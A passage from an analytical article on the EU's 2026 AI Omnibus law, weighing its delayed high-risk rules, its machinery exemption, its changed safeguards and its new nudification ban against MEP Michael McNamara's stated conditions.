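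All of this concerns companies more than the people the Act protects. The €5 billion is a saving for businesses, and it covers the data and cybersecurity changes as well as the AI Act. It doesn't measure what a job applicant would lose if the rules on hiring software took effect 16 months late. The Commission also plans a broader "fitness check" of how its digital laws work together, but the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, says this is planned for early 2027, after the AI Omnibus had to be in force.

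The lack of an assessment matters less for the delay than for the other amendments. It was clear without a long study that the standards were late, although one might have helped to decide how long the delay should be. Dropping the registration duty under Article 6(3) is a better example of what McNamara feared. It would have saved companies some paperwork but weakened protection by removing the public's means of finding out which systems were exempt from the high-risk rules. Other parts of the package, such as a single platform for reporting cybersecurity incidents, could save work without an obvious loss to anyone, and McNamara agreed that some of the proposed changes were "genuine simplification".

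Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, criticised the AI Omnibus from the opposite side to McNamara. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called its changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had only gained time. If she is right, the final text largely avoided the deregulation McNamara feared, but it did not simplify much for companies either.

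A separate law that only moved the dates would have avoided much of this argument. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act delays could be separated out* that the Commission considered one in December 2025 as a fallback in case the package stalled. It would have suited McNamara's stated position, since he accepted a delay but distrusted the changes that came with it. But he also used the wider law to add a ban on "nudification" tools. That ban was not in the Commission's proposal, so the Commission had not assessed its impact either.

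## How the 2026 law compares with his tests

McNamara never listed his conditions in one place, but his statements from June 2025 to January 2026 make his position fairly clear. He would accept a short delay with a known end if missing standards were the reason for it. He wanted the other amendments to make the Act easier to apply without weakening its core safeguards, and he did not want lobbyists or foreign governments to dictate them. The AI Omnibus does well against his conditions on timing, but its results on the others are more mixed. The widest exemption proposed came from the Parliament, not the Commission.

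### A fixed date instead of a trigger

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules under Annex III to start six months after it confirmed that enough support was ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Those under Annex I would start twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Governments had found this trigger unclear. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys also predicted disputes over what would happen if the standards covered only some of the requirements. In a joint opinion that Kennedys summarises, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that there were objective reasons for some delay but warned that movable dates could undermine legal certainty and affect fundamental rights.

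In March, the European Parliament (2026) published a committee report, with McNamara and Kokalari as rapporteurs, that removed the trigger and kept only the two latest dates. The final law has the same dates.

The certainty of fixed dates could mean that people wait longer for protection. If the Commission had declared on 1 January 2027 that enough support was ready, a company selling CV-sorting software would have had to comply from 1 July 2027. The law gives it until 2 December 2027, so job applicants wait five months longer. For a surgical robot, the same declaration would have started the rules on 1 January 2028, seven months before the fixed date.

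The fixed dates cause no extra delay if the Commission would have been slow to decide. For hiring software, a decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the rules' latest possible start date would have arrived first. Work on the standards has been slow enough to make such a late decision plausible. The reference for the first standard appeared in the Official Journal only in October 2026, and the Commission still has to review the others. But the Commission could also have relied on its own guidelines, so an earlier decision was possible.

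How experts draft the standards is still in dispute too. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, raised this with the Commission on 27 November. Digital rights groups had complained in 2025 that industry had too much influence over the drafting, and outsiders cannot easily check that complaint while so much of the work is not public.

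The law delays the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for Annex I systems by 12, less than the two years that European companies had asked for. It does not change the start date of the general-purpose model duties. McNamara never said how long a delay could be without losing the "momentum" he worried about, so it is hard to say whether 16 months is short enough. The EU could also pass another law and move the dates again. In the preamble to its March text, the Parliament urged the Commission to have the support ready in time "to avoid further delays", but that cannot make standards bodies work faster.

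### Products with their own safety laws

The fiercest argument was over Annex I, which has two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, on top of the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, the requirements apply only once the EU has written them into the product's own law.

The Parliament's March text moved every law in Section A to Section B. The maker of a surgical robot would then have dealt mainly with medical device law. The argument was that overlapping laws make companies repeat some work without making anyone safer. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Kokalari said the EU should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

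The March text treated the Act's requirements as essential safety requirements under each product law and allowed the Commission to adapt them through delegated acts, secondary rules that the Parliament or the Council can block. This risked a gap in protection, because until the Commission adopted those acts, manufacturers and inspectors would have had little guidance on how the requirements applied to a particular product.

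DIGITALEUROPE had asked for much the same change in February, so on this point the Parliament went further than the Commission towards meeting an industry demand. In January, McNamara had complained that the Commission's draft mirrored companies' requests. He was now co-rapporteur on a text open to a similar complaint. The committee report has an annex declaring outside input, which is more than the Commission had offered, but readers cannot tell from a list of contacts whose arguments changed the text.

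McNamara's comment after the committee vote was lukewarm. He welcomed a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties", and the only part he singled out was the ban on nudification apps. That suggests he saw the product exemptions as a concession needed for a majority, although he did not say so.

Negotiators met on 28 April and failed to agree after 12 hours. People with direct knowledge of the talks told Foo of Reuters that some governments and some members of the Parliament had insisted on exempting industries that already had their own product safety rules.

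The Greens gave a more partisan account. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* accused the EPP, Kokalari's group, of blocking a deal, with far-right support, for the sake of "a handful of German companies". It also accused Virkkunen of proposing a two-week break instead of acting as an honest broker. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the Greens on McNamara's committee, said that industry's wish for exemptions had prevailed in the EPP and "part of Renew", McNamara's own group. She also said that the Council had been open to compromise. Her claim about the Council fits poorly with what Foo's sources said about some governments, and the Greens had an obvious interest in blaming their rivals.

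McNamara was more diplomatic when he looked back on the negotiations in July. He called them "fast and fierce" and recalled late sessions in which "positions appeared irreconcilable", but he didn't blame anyone.

The deal, reached early on 7 May, exempted only machinery. Machinery makers now follow their own safety law, to which the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) gives the Commission this power for five years from 27 July 2026, with automatic renewal unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

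The other Section A products stay under the AI Act. If product-specific law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can switch off the matching AI Act requirement, but it must not lower the level of protection. A toy maker, for example, could avoid a duplicate requirement but still be covered by the Act.

In June McNamara described the result as "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards". "Limited" is fair, since the March text would also have covered medical devices and toys. The safeguards are less certain because they depend on how the Commission uses its new power. The Commission had not proposed the machinery exemption, so, like the nudification ban, it entered the law without an impact assessment. The lack of an assessment is in tension with McNamara's warning in January that urgency cannot replace evidence.

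The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether the AI inside a product is high-risk. Unlike the delay, this change is permanent. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the test is whether the provider intends the AI to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that stops a lift door from closing on someone would count, but software that only shortens the wait for the lift would not. The test is sensible, but it gives weight to how a company describes its own product, so inspectors will have to check whether the description is true.

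### Safeguards kept, softened and added

On the other disputed safeguards, it helps to compare the final law with the original Act as well as with the Commission's proposal.

| Safeguard | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering an Annex III system that its provider judges not high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Commission and governments encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
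| Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All AI systems, if necessary | All AI systems, if strictly necessary |
| Watermarking by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Nudification tools | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

On every point, the final law protects people more than the proposal would have. Compared with the original Act, though, the AI literacy duty is weaker, more companies can use sensitive data, and existing systems got four extra months to comply with the watermarking requirement.

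In November 2025, McNamara and his Renew colleagues had publicly committed themselves to keeping the registration duty. The data protection authorities also favoured keeping it, for practical reasons. They thought that dropping it would save a negligible amount, and that companies might be tempted to declare borderline systems not high-risk if outsiders couldn't see them doing so. The Parliament kept the duty in its March text and asked only for a shorter form.

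The change on sensitive data is harder to judge. A company often cannot tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. The preamble's example is tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could shut some people out of a service. But each extra company that handles such data adds a risk that it will leak or be used for another purpose. The data protection authorities wanted to limit any wider use to cases where bias could do serious harm. The final law restores the strict test and the original safeguards, which addresses part of their concern.

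Watermarking here means marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The Parliament had wanted existing systems to comply by 2 November 2026, so the final date was a compromise much closer to its position than to the Commission's. Systems launched from 2 August 2026 onwards got no extra time. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the extension ended on 2 December and that providers that miss the deadline risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

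The law also changes enforcement by having the Commission's AI Office supervise many AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both the model and the system. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm, get some of the relief that smaller firms already had.

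McNamara counts wider access to regulatory sandboxes among the law's benefits for small firms. But the law also gives governments longer to set up the sandboxes, until 2 August 2027, so some firms may have to wait for access.

### The nudification ban

McNamara is proudest of the ban on AI tools that make fake intimate images of real people. The ban responded to a scandal in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. In Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, he says he "made sure this issue was brought into the AI Act Omnibus". Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, also backed a similar amendment on the governments' side.

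The final ban is wider than the Parliament's March version, which covered images and videos, because it adds audio and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such content, or a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such content with it and the company has not taken reasonable measures to stop them. An organisation that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the banned material, so a publisher that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary illustrations does not break it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

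The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported research for Green members of the Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU that afternoon. Only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU.

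The first day is too early to call the ban a failure. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping the spread of these tools, which could reduce traffic to the sites even if their owners ignore the law. Setting up national enforcement is slower. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that in late November 81 members of the Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium's draft law still had no date for a vote in its parliament. Governments that are late in appointing authorities for this ban may well be late for the high-risk rules too, and a longer deadline would not by itself fix that.

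### Votes and verdicts

Support in the Parliament fell as the text changed. After the committees voted 101 to 9 in favour, the full chamber backed the negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law passed on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, but 174 members abstained. The totals do not show whether they wanted more exemptions or fewer. After the Council approved it, the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

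The two co-rapporteurs described the law differently in the June debate. Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. According to the European Parliament, McNamara said the aim was legal certainty, achieved by "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture", with stronger protections where possible. His description is closer to the text, which pauses the high-risk rules rather than the whole Act and leaves most of the high-risk requirements unchanged.

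Raposo objects to preserving the Act's architecture because doing so also preserves what she considers its excessive demands. Companies will face them in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Whether she is right depends on how heavy the requirements turn out to be in practice, which nobody will know until companies have to follow them.

Isabelle Roccia of IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, doubted that the law would deliver certainty. In *A view from Brussels*, she noted that negotiators had rushed the original Act to meet a political deadline and had now rushed the changes to it to meet another, partly of their own making. She wondered whether more time two years earlier might have avoided some of the faults. Her doubt is a fair challenge to McNamara's main claim for the law, because companies now have firm dates but are still waiting for most of the standards and have already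 seen the EU change a date once.

McNamara was wary of the rest of the digital omnibus, which would change the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several laws on data and cybersecurity. In July he wrote that some of those changes deserved "far more scrutiny than a fast-track process allows". Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of most of the largest technology companies, had just taken over the Council presidency. He wanted Ireland to show that it served Europeans, not "whichever Big Tech executive happened to visit Dublin most recently".
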